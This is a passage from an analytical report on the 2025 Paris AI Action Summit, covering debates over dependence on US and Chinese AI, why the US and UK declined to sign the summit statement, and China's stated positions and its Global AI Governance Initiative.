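China could also gain influence gradually. If developers around the world build on Chinese models, Chinese companies will have more say over tools and technical standards, and their customers may come to rely on the next release. According to the Los Angeles Times, China argues that open-source AI benefits everyone, while critics see it as a way to spread Beijing's influence. For open-weight models, this gradual influence is a more plausible worry than the seizure of infrastructure, though less alarming.

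### Dependence on American suppliers

Vance wanted other countries to use American AI built on American chips, which would make them dependent too. Some of his objections to authoritarian suppliers also apply to American ones. The adage about being the product came out of Silicon Valley, where companies had long offered free services and earned money from users' data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows US authorities to require American providers to hand over data they store abroad. The limits on chip exports to some EU members had already shown that Washington could restrict what even its allies could buy.

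A stronger example came in June 2026, when the US government suspended access to the latest models of Anthropic, a leading American AI company. *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that this created tensions between the United States and its allies. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June, and that the models returned on 1 July. The suspension lasted less than three weeks and did not amount to seizing anyone's infrastructure, but it showed that a decision in Washington could take away a tool people were using, which is not possible with weights that a user has already downloaded.

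Even so, when the G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian just after the suspension, they agreed that the West should work together to restrict the most capable models and contain China. Perhaps they saw dependence on the United States as a much smaller danger, or perhaps they had no good alternative.

Vance's defenders could answer that depending on the United States is safer than depending on China, because foreign customers have more protection against abuse there. US prosecutors generally need a court's approval to read the contents of someone's messages, companies can and do sue the government, and journalists can report what it does. China has no comparable checks on its security services. Most of the Europeans in the hall also represented military allies of the United States. These points are a good answer to the fear of spying but are less reassuring about supply, since the US government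 can change export rules quickly and foreign customers have no vote in its elections.

Macron responded by presenting Europe as a "third way" that would regulate AI without stifling it and avoid relying too much on either the United States or China. This was the most direct European alternative to Vance's offer, although France still needed American chips to pursue it.

### How European leaders and analysts replied

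Von der Leyen, the Commission president, spoke after Vance and avoided a quarrel. According to heise's German report *AI summit in Paris*, she did not address his attack on the EU and China at all. She defended the principle of regulation, saying that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe". She also gave a commercial reason, quoted in The National's *JD Vance tells AI summit Europe made a mistake* (2025): "Safety is in the interest of business." The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation* reports one indirect reply, her complaint that people tell Europe "too often" to follow in others' footsteps.

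But she conceded a good deal. She promised to cut red tape and announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres. The German broadcaster DW counted the words "rules" and "regulations" only once in her speech. When she met Vance that afternoon, she praised the part of his speech about optimism, and Sanger did not hear her mention their differences on strategy.

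Macron was firmer when he closed the summit. Like von der Leyen, he wanted simpler rules, but he argued that people would reject AI if they did not trust it. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," he said, and he called for international governance. This is the best reply to Vance's second point because it disputes his assumption that rules and growth conflict. Neither leader offered much evidence to settle the matter, and no one in Paris tried to answer the empirical question of whether the EU's particular rules create trust or only costs.

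The Europeans said little about the warning itself. Macron's third way implied that he did not accept the choice of partners Vance presented, but he did not argue that Chinese technology was safe. That would have been hard to argue when several European countries were already removing Huawei equipment from their networks.

American supporters liked that the speech rejected European caution. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised it as a case for "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before trying something new. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of machine learning, called it the most forceful speech on AI's opportunities that she had heard from a head of state (Vance was vice president).

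Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French think tank, thought Vance's speech reflected the agenda of American technology bosses, which she called "very anti-regulation and very anti-European". Worldcrunch saw the speech and the US refusal to sign the Paris statement as part of a wider rejection of multilateral diplomacy. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington and sat on the summit's steering committee, told POLITICO it was "stunning" that the Americans had left talk of safe and reliable AI to the Chinese.

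Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shared one of Vance's main concerns, that democracies should control AI. He called the summit a "missed opportunity" both to ensure this and to prepare for safety threats from the technology itself. His position shows that a government could take Vance's view of China and still want strict safety rules at home, so Vance could have warned about authoritarian regimes without dismissing the rest of the safety agenda.

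### The dinner, the hall and the photograph

Journalists also read a message into Vance's movements, most famously his departure from the dinner that Macron gave at the Élysée Palace on the evening of 10 February, before the speech. Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*, a Turkish report, relays *The Telegraph*'s account from Dominique Seux, the only French journalist at the dinner. According to Seux, Vance left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN", and clearly took Zhang's words as "pure anti-Trumpism". *The Times*, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, also reported that Vance walked out in protest at Chinese comments, but named no witness.

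Worldcrunch instead reports that Vance stood up and left just before Zhang took the floor. If so, he may still have been refusing to listen to a Chinese leader, but he could not have been objecting to what Zhang said.

The pool reports do not settle whether Vance left the dinner in protest. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025*, recorded his arrival at 8:26 pm but not when or why he left. Vance spoke only politely of the evening, thanking Macron for the "lovely dinner" at the start of his speech and agreeing with Modi that afternoon that it had been "very nice". Courtesy would explain both remarks, so they are weak evidence against a protest.

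The claim that Vance left early is therefore fairly well supported, though the reports may all come from one or two people in the room. His motive is much less certain. The claim that he left in protest rests on Seux's interpretation. It is plausible, since it fits what Vance said about authoritarian regimes the next morning. But he may have left because he was tired, having landed that day after a flight with his three young children, or because he had a speech to give the next day.

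Vance's departure from the hall on 11 February is better documented. POLITICO reported that he left soon after speaking, without staying for all the later speakers. Brussels Signal's *US VP Vance slams EU censorship at Paris AI Summit* (2025), citing a French television journalist, adds that he missed later speeches by von der Leyen and Macron. He had sat through Macron's opening remarks and all of Modi's speech, so Coda Story's claim that he did not wait to hear others speak is overstated.

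Vance also missed the leaders' group photograph, according to *The Times*, which gave no reason. He probably planned to leave early. The programme that Sanger sent out at 9:11 pm on 10 February, the night before the speech, already listed the speech, lunch at the Élysée and then meetings at the American ambassador's residence. By 11:16 the next morning the reporters with him were on their way to the palace, although his car did not arrive until 1:08 pm. He may have had time for the photograph and chosen not to stay, or he may have had another engagement.

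Vance had lunch with Macron afterwards, and the White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025) called their talk productive and listed cooperation on improving AI models among the subjects. He then met von der Leyen and, later, Modi. He had no announced meeting with Zhang.

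## Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The US government gave no reason for its refusal at the time and does not appear to have given one since. Vance did not mention the Paris statement in his speech. The evidence about American objections therefore comes from press reports, mostly citing unnamed sources, and from presidential orders and later speeches on related subjects. The British government did give reasons, but many people suspected that it was following Washington.

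### What US officials said later

The closest thing to an official American explanation came a year later from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who led the US delegation to the New Delhi summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity, then said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He named "climate or equity" as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy, and warned countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the speech's main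 themes.

Kratsios did not say any of this was why the United States refused to sign in Paris. But he criticised one forum by name, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". A government that already held his views in February 2025 would have had good reason not to join the Paris signatories in supporting that dialogue.

This evidence is weaker because it dates from after the decision, and governments sometimes work out a principle only after making the decision it seems to explain. The United States also endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, so its opposition to global governance did not rule out every international text on AI.

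### The words "inclusive" and "sustainable"

Most press reports from February 2025 attributed the refusal to wording. *The Times* reported that the Trump administration opposed the phrase "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language, but it cited no source. heise relayed a similar report from POLITICO. According to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*, the American objections were public by 10 February, the day before the refusal, which makes them more credible than an explanation guessed at afterwards.

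The claim is less well supported than the number of articles suggests, since several of them may trace back to POLITICO. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, was more careful, saying that people "widely speculated" about the role of the diversity language. Transformer had predicted trouble when it published the January draft, because of the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. It was right about the outcome, but it based its prediction on the text and Trump's politics, and did not report what any US official had said.

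The words "inclusive" and "sustainable" would have been hard to remove. Counting the title, the draft of 30 January uses "inclusive" five times and "sustainable" six times, and both are in the closing sentence. The Council of the EU circulated a note on 7 February that mentions "a minor update in the title", but both words were in the title before and after the update. If Washington asked France to drop them, France either refused or thought it was too late. The new US administration had been in office for ten days on the date of the draft, and by a week later EU member states had approved their endorsement. Changing the title after that would probably have meant going back to 27 governments just before the summit.

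#### The orders of January 2025

These words might have caused a problem partly because Trump had signed several executive orders, which are presidential instructions to federal agencies.

On 20 January, President Trump ordered agencies to close their programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion, along with offices for "environmental justice". An order the next day put pressure on federal contractors to drop similar programmes. Both orders were about hiring, contracts and spending in the United States. In the Paris statement, "inclusive" mostly means open to more countries and groups, and "diversity" refers to languages and to the range of organisations developing AI. The orders therefore did not prevent the United States from signing, but they made it politically awkward for any official to recommend a text with "Inclusive" in its title. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison,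 who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, called the refusal "unsurprising" from an administration that "blacklists these terms".

The statement also mentions "gender equality". Another order of 20 January required federal employees to write "sex" instead of "gender" in official documents, but none of the reports mentions an American objection to the statement's phrase.

On his first day in office, Trump also ordered the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement. The statement does not mention that agreement, but it does refer to the similarly named "Paris Pact for People and the Planet", which Macron launched in 2023 to raise money for development and climate action in poorer countries. That reference, the passage on energy and the priority of making AI sustainable "for people and the planet" plainly conflicted with the new administration's climate policy.

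Trump's order on AI of 23 January aimed to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" through American dominance, as quoted in the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit*. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as quoted in Mando Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). An official who regarded inclusion as a social agenda could have found the title of the Paris statement incompatible with the order. The order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. In February the administration had a goal for AI but no detailed policy, which may have made it cautious about any text it had not helped to shape from the start.

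An American statement at the UN is stronger evidence than any of these orders. On 4 March 2025, three weeks after the summit, a US representative told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the Sustainable Development Goals, which the Paris signatories wanted to advance. A year earlier, the Biden administration had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, whose title ends with "for sustainable development". The US objection to this language therefore began under Trump.

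### Multilateralism

The *Financial Times* gave a different reason in *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. An official from a signatory country who was present for talks on the text said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. This is a single unnamed source, but one with direct knowledge of the talks, which *The Times* did not offer for its account.

The newspaper gave as an example the priority on reinforcing international cooperation, which seems too mild to have caused a refusal. The word "multilateral" appears only once in the January draft, in a reference to existing initiatives. The objection was more likely to the passage on the two UN bodies, because it was one of the few that committed signatories to anything.

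The new administration was already pulling back from the UN. Trump ordered US withdrawal from the World Health Organization on 20 January. On 4 February, a week before the summit closed, he ended US participation in the UN Human Rights Council and ordered reviews of US membership of UNESCO and every other international organisation. Signing the Paris statement would have meant endorsing UNESCO's work on AI ethics just after Trump had told officials to consider leaving UNESCO.

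CSIS mentions both explanations, and they are compatible. France might have resolved an objection to the two adjectives with a new title and light editing, but an objection to the UN's role would have required it to give up much of what it wanted on governance. Vance's speech had left room for international rules that help companies, so the objection was not to all international rules. The available evidence does not show which objection mattered more to the decision-makers.

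### Regulation and China's signature

Resistance to regulation is a less convincing explanation, since the Paris statement did not regulate anything. PYMNTS's *US and UK Decline to Endorse AI Summit Statement* (2025), a summary of a Reuters report, says that a source close to the organisers had expected the refusal because Washington resisted stringent regulation. But the summary wrongly describes Vance as representing the Biden administration, so it may not report the source's remarks carefully either.

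Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence suggested to Reuters that the administration believed "safety equals regulation, regulation equals losing that opportunity". A government with that view might distrust even a voluntary text, but the Paris statement contained so little on safety that it gave such a government less to worry about than the Seoul texts would have.

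No source reports that China's signature played any part in the refusal, though Vance's warning that morning might suggest it did. The reported objections all concern the text, and journalists were writing about them before France published the list of signatories. The Biden administration had signed alongside China at Bletchley, and the Trump administration later did so in New Delhi. Someone in Washington may have disliked seeing China's World AI Conference among the follow-up events, but this is a guess. The *Financial Times* linked the harder American stance to the race against China, but as background to the refusal rather than a reason for it.

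### Who was in the American delegation

A few days before the summit, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled plans to send officials from the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, including staff from Commerce's US AI Safety Institute. The report cited three unnamed people, two close to the plans and one briefed on them. Neither the departments nor the institute commented.

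A spokesperson for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy confirmed that Lynne Parker, its principal deputy director, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior adviser on AI, would attend the summit. Parker is a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the White House before, so the delegation had technical knowledge, but it did not include the people whose job was to test advanced models for dangers.

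That absence was conspicuous because the United States had helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco only three months earlier and was its first chair. Disorder during the change of government could explain part of it, since the US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just left and new administrations often cancel trips that their predecessors planned. But according to Rachovitsa, the United States later took no part in the network's second and third joint testing exercises either. In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

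The make-up of the delegation shows that the administration gave safety testing a low priority in Paris. The reported decision to leave the institute's staff behind came before Vance expressed that priority on stage. But the make-up of the delegation does not explain the refusal to sign, since the text contained hardly anything about safety and a team without safety testers could have signed it.

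### Britain's stated reasons

On 11 February the prime minister's spokesman at first said only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interest and that he was "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. Later that day the government said that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

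Both complaints are fair. The text does not specify who is responsible for what in governance, and it omits the biological and cyber dangers that Britain had stressed at Bletchley.

Other British explanations suggest that Britain disliked something the text contained, as well as what it left out. *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (LBC, 2025) reports that a Downing Street spokesman also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity". In *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) report that the minister responsible for AI said there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with". A person close to the government told the *Financial Times* that the wording was "too restrictive", and a government source told Reuters about language that Britain had been unable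 to amend.

Members of the House of Lords tried for months to find out what that was:

- **26 February 2025:** Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered a written question about whether the government would suggest amendments. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the two complaints and did not propose any.
- **29 April:** Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat, asked which words the government had wanted removed. Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025) has Vallance's reply, an offer to write to her with "the precise details".
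- **7 July:** The Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked why Britain had refused. In Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Twycross, a culture minister, also offers to write.
- **24 July:** The letter from Twycross (2025) gave the February explanation again, almost word for word, without identifying a clause.

Twycross added that Britain still intended to legislate on AI, and that this legislation had to fit "within a broader global approach to AI security". Whatever its objections to the Paris text, the British government did not share the later American view that global governance of AI is wrong in principle.

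### Did Britain follow Washington?

A Downing Street spokesman said of the UK's refusal to sign, "This isn't about the US," and the next day a minister, Alex Norris, said the government made decisions "based on what's best for the British people", according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* (2025).

The spokesman's claim not to know the American position is hard to take literally. On 10 February, with the American objections already in the press, Peter Kyle told POLITICO that Britain was "in negotiations" over the text. He also called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM. British ministers must at least have seen the press reports, so perhaps the spokesman meant that the US government had not formally given Britain its reasons.

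Britain also had a reason to avoid annoying Trump. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* explains that Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him while moving closer to the EU. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". International Intrigue's *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* repeated an unconfirmed rumour that Starmer had stayed away from Paris to keep out of a transatlantic quarrel.

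Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, told reporters that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". This is weaker evidence against the government than it sounds, because if its main complaint was about omissions, it would have no specific sentence to object to. The institute's director, Gaia Marcus, complained in Computer Weekly that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, which is similar to what the government was saying.

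A better reason for doubt is that a thin text is usually still worth signing. The statement was non-binding, Britain agreed with most of it, and nothing in it prevented further work on security. Canada, Australia and Japan had supported the safety texts in Seoul, and all three signed in Paris. The January draft already had the same omissions. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". He did not explain why, but at least one British specialist thought the American decision should influence Britain's.

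Britain still differed from the United States on several issues. It joined the coalition on sustainable AI, which suggests it did not share Washington's reported dislike of the word "sustainable", and it co-signed the French analysis of cyber risks. According to *The Times*, Kyle promised on 10 February to keep Britain's online safety rules and introduce mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. Vance attacked this sort of rule the next day. Britain also later helped lead the joint testing exercises that the United States skipped.

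Kyle's promise on testing looked less firm two weeks after the summit, when Labour sources told *The Guardian* that the government had delayed its AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If they were right, the American position was affecting British AI policy that month on a matter with larger consequences than a non-binding statement.

#### The new name of the AI Safety Institute

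On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the day Britain refused to sign, the prime minister's spokesman had cited the institute, under its old name, as proof that Britain wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset".

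Rachovitsa sees the refusal to sign and the institute's new name together as a British turn away from safety and towards American priorities. She notes that the institute also removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public materials, and that the US standards agency told its partner scientists to drop terms like "AI fairness". The British and American changes are similar, and dropping bias from the institute's work also suited Vance, who had complained about ideological bias in AI.

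But the new name also supports the government's account. Ministers had said that the Paris text was too weak on security, and they then put "security" in the institute's name. Governments rarely reorganise an institute in three days, so the government had probably decided to emphasise security before the summit and did not invent the concern on 11 February.

Rachovitsa also exaggerates when she writes that the British institute now focuses only on security, which she defines as protection against outside threats and malicious actors. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on a central problem of AI safety, how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

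heise mentions reports of a motive somewhere between independence and obedience. London supposedly thought that a joint declaration made sense only if the United States, as the leading AI nation, supported it, and it did not want to oppose the Americans. The first half of this is a reasonable view about governance and does not require any wish to please Trump. A statement on coordinating AI governance is worth less without the country where most of the leading companies are based.

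The evidence suggests that British officials did find the text weak on security, and that the American refusal tipped the decision. If the United States had signed, Britain would probably not have refused alone, because it had founded the summit series and mostly agreed with the text. No document or named official confirms that the American refusal swayed Britain, and the government has consistently denied it.

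### Too much in the text, or too little

CSIS concluded that the two governments refused "for very different reasons", which is true of the reported American reasons and the official British ones. The US reportedly thought the text said too much about inclusion, the environment and the UN, while the UK said there was too little about security and how governance would work in practice. Of the British explanations, only "too restrictive" and the vaguer remarks about disagreement resemble the American ones, and "too restrictive" was never the government's official position.

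No simple edit would have satisfied both governments. France could have addressed the UK's complaint about security by adding a paragraph on weapons and cyberattacks, but the text would still have contained everything the United States reportedly disliked. Removing "inclusive", "sustainable" and the UN bodies might have satisfied the United States, but it would have made the text even less clear about global governance, and France would have lost much of what it had called the summit to achieve.

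The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Its complaint was much closer to the British one than to the American one. A country could therefore refuse to sign because it wanted stronger action on AI risk, or because of objections that had little to do with risk.

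## What the Chinese delegation said and why China signed

China's government has said very little about why it signed the Paris statement. The foreign ministry commented on the signature in one sentence the day after the summit, and the government does not appear to have published any account of the decision. Any explanation therefore has to rest on Chinese officials' statements around the time of the summit, China's earlier positions on AI governance, and its record of signing or declining other texts.

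### The delegation

A week before the summit, China seemed likely to send someone more senior than Zhang Guoqing. *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025), an AFP report of 4 February, listed Ding Xuexiang among the leading guests. Ding is the highest-ranking of China's four vice premiers and sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, which runs the Communist Party. Zhang belongs only to the wider Politburo. On 7 February the foreign ministry announced that Zhang would go, without mentioning Ding. Beijing may have changed its mind, or AFP's information may have been wrong, so the apparent switch is poor evidence that China was unenthusiastic about the summit.

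Zhang travelled as President Xi Jinping's "special representative". *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that China's delegation to Bletchley had a lower-ranking leader, a vice minister of science and technology who was not a special representative. China was therefore taking the Paris summit more seriously than Bletchley, though its reasons probably included the other guests and its relations with France as well as AI.

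Zhang is responsible for industry, information technology and work safety, which in China means preventing accidents in places such as mines and factories. In Geopolitechs's view, he sees AI mainly as a tool for industry. On provincial tours in 2024, he visited makers of robots and electric cars and urged them to combine AI with manufacturing. That background suited the summit, which France had designed around investment and practical uses. Chinese specialists on AI risk were also in Paris, but they spoke at side events. One of them, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, called there for cooperation on AI safety free of "geopolitical interference", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

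### What China wanted beforehand

On 7 February, a reporter from *China Daily*, a state newspaper, asked what China expected from the summit. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said that Zhang's visit would help carry out what Xi and Macron had agreed in 2024. He added that China wanted to advance the UN's Global Digital Compact, and he invited other countries to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025).

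The draft statement of 30 January already cited the compact and listed the conference, so by the time Lin spoke, China could expect the statement to mention both things he named. China may have asked for them during the drafting, but no published document shows this. France had its own reasons to cite the compact, which it had planned to support since 2024.

Lin also said that China was committed to the "development and security" of AI. Geopolitechs translates the same words as "development and safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both security and safety, so it can refer to accidents, misuse, cyberattacks or threats to the state. English readers of official Chinese texts often cannot tell which the speaker meant, and a promise to protect *anquan* does not necessarily include keeping AI systems under control.

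### Zhang's speech and his meeting with Macron

Zhang spoke on 10 February, the day before Vance, so his offer of cooperation was not a reply to Vance's warning, although many newspapers printed the two side by side. China's government does not appear to have released the full speech. The longest official summary is Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), which the government also posted on its website.

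According to Xinhua, Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI. He called AI an important force behind a new industrial transformation, and said that China had always taken part in AI governance "with a highly responsible attitude". He presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as China's contribution. He asked other countries to support the principle of "AI for good", cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits of AI more widely and improve global governance. He said this would help build "a community with a shared future for mankind", Xi's standard phrase for the international order he wants.

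Chinese state media differ on the invitation Zhang made at the end. Xinhua reports that he invited software developers to the Global Developer Conference in Shanghai, starting on 21 February. *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025), from the state's international broadcaster CGTN, says he invited all parties to the World AI Conference. He may have mentioned both. It was a good time to invite developers, because their conference was less than two weeks away and came a month after DeepSeek's R1, when Chinese open-weight models were attracting attention from programmers around the world.

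The summaries contain no proposal on a particular risk, no offer of money and no new policy. Zhang may have gone into more detail in the hall, but Chinese officials evidently did not think it worth publicising. His offer was easier to make than Vance's demands because nobody had to give anything up to accept it. It did not address the worries about surveillance, censorship and data that Vance raised the next morning.

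Zhang met Macron the same day. According to Xinhua, he said that China was ready to carry out the agreements between the two presidents and develop relations over "the next 60 years", a reference to the 60th anniversary of diplomatic ties in 2024. Xinhua also reported that Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said that France "firmly upholds strategic autonomy", the idea that Europe should be able to act without depending on the United States. Beijing had an obvious interest in publicising that phrase, but it is consistent with Macron's public talk of a "third way". Xinhua did not report any discussion of AI policy between the two men.

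Zhang also attended the Élysée dinner and joined the leaders' photograph that Vance missed.

### What Beijing said about the signature and about Vance

On 12 February, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about the summit. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that signing "shows our positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). This is the full official explanation. It describes the impression China wanted to give, but does not identify any clause that China valued or disliked.

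Guo said, correctly, that the statement listed the World AI Conference as a milestone. He also said that the summit "spoke highly" of China's work on a UN resolution about AI capacity building, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with the backing of more than 140 countries, including the United States. Speakers in Paris may have praised it, but the statement's signatories only acknowledged "United Nations General Assembly Resolutions", without naming any. That wording also covers an earlier American-sponsored resolution.

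An AFP reporter then asked Guo to respond to Vance's remarks and the American refusal to sign. Without mentioning Vance or the United States, Guo said that China took AI safety seriously, supported open-source technology and helped developing countries. He said it opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", invoking national security too broadly, and turning trade and technology into political issues.

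Guo's 12 February reply to Vance's remarks was a prepared position. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2025* (2025) shows that he had given the same answer, almost word for word, to a question about DeepSeek two days earlier, before Vance spoke. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance’s remarks* (2025) presented the reply as a rebuttal, but the reply's main effect was to avoid an argument with Washington about the summit.

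Guo did not comment on the British refusal, and nobody at the briefing asked him to. If he had, he might have been polite, because Foreign Minister Wang Yi was due in Britain that week for the two countries' first strategic dialogue in years.

The state press was less restrained. *China pursues AI development benefiting all* (Cao, 2025), a front-page article in *China Daily*'s global edition, opened with the American absence from the "collective pledge" and cited analysts who thought this absence made Xi's initiative more relevant. Cao also wrote that Vance would not open American AI to everyone, a slanted summary because Vance had offered it to most of the world and promised to keep certain capabilities from adversaries. In the *Global Times*, Fudan University professor Shen Yi blamed "hegemony" for divisions over AI.

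CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) covered Vance's attack on European regulation and the British government's reasons for not signing, but left out Vance's warning about authoritarian partners, in which he accused China.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General five days later, in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (China's Permanent Mission to the UN, 2023). It submitted the same text to a UN commission two years later, in *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (Government of China, 2025). The initiative is therefore a good guide to what China officially wanted in February 2025.

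The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a short preamble and eleven recommendations. Like the Paris statement, it is mostly a list of principles, and the two texts overlap a good deal.

| Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity building | Assistance to developing countries, to close gaps in AI and in governing it | "Need and urgency" of helping them build AI capacity |
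| United Nations | Discussions on a new institution to govern AI | A global dialogue and a scientific panel |
| Open models | AI technology available on open-source terms | Open models that comply with national frameworks |
| National choice | Respect for sovereignty and for different policies | Countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" |
| Human rights | "Rights and interests", but not "human rights" | AI that is "human rights based" |
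| Gender | No gender bias in data, algorithms or products | Gender equality, as a subject for reflection |
| Severe risk | Testing by level of risk, human control, action against misuse by terrorists | Nothing specific |
| Restrictions on technology | Opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" | Nothing |

The two texts are closest on capacity building. China argued in both the initiative and its UN resolution that poorer countries should have a bigger share of AI and more say over its rules. France had reached a similar position from its complaint that most countries weren't part of any major AI initiative. China also has a practical interest, because countries that receive training and computing power from China may later buy Chinese technology.

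China wanted a stronger role for the UN than the Paris statement supported. The signatories backed two bodies that can discuss and advise, whereas the initiative envisages an international institution that would govern AI. China later pursued this idea itself when Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the World AI Conference in July 2025, as reported in China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi gave the keynote address in person the following year, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026). The Paris statement mentioned the conference in only a few words, but they gave China 57 other countries' endorsement of a meeting that it was turning into its main venue for AI diplomacy.

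Support for open models had become more useful to China since 2023. When Xi announced the initiative, the best-known open-weight models were American, especially Meta's Llama. By the Paris summit, DeepSeek's R1 was among the strongest, so a text that favoured open models also helped a Chinese product. The condition about national frameworks meant the text did not affect Beijing's domestic censorship rules.

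China could read the phrase about countries' ownership of their transition strategies as support for each country's right to govern AI in its own way, but the drafters may not have meant that. The phrase comes from Macron's Paris Pact for People and the Planet, where "transition" mainly concerns the economy and the climate.

#### The clauses that fit less well

In the initiative, China writes of respecting the "rights and interests of humanity" and of various groups, but avoids the term "human rights". The English text of the Paris statement uses the term twice and also refers to human rights law. China's government rejects most foreign criticism of its record on rights, and the surveillance and censorship Vance cited are hard to reconcile with AI that is "human rights based".

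These clauses still did little to discourage China from signing. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, also refers to the protection of human rights. Beijing does not reject the term but argues that rights to subsistence and development come first, so it can sign such language and interpret it in its own way. The Paris text also assigned no one to check whether a signatory's AI systems respected rights. The reference to gender equality was even easier to accept, since gender equality is official policy in China and the signatories only proposed to reflect on it.

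The statement also acknowledged the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which China belongs to. In the initiative, China objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, probably meaning the United States and its allies. Acknowledging these bodies was a small concession, but it is one of several signs that China accepted a text that another government wrote. If Beijing had written the statement, it would surely have included its complaint about export controls.

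China's 2023 initiative is stronger on risk than the Paris statement. In the initiative, China calls for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The Paris statement contains neither idea. China therefore signed a text with weaker safety expectations than those it had publicly proposed for everyone in 2023. Signing does not show that China had abandoned those positions, but it did nothing to advance them.

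### The joint statement with France

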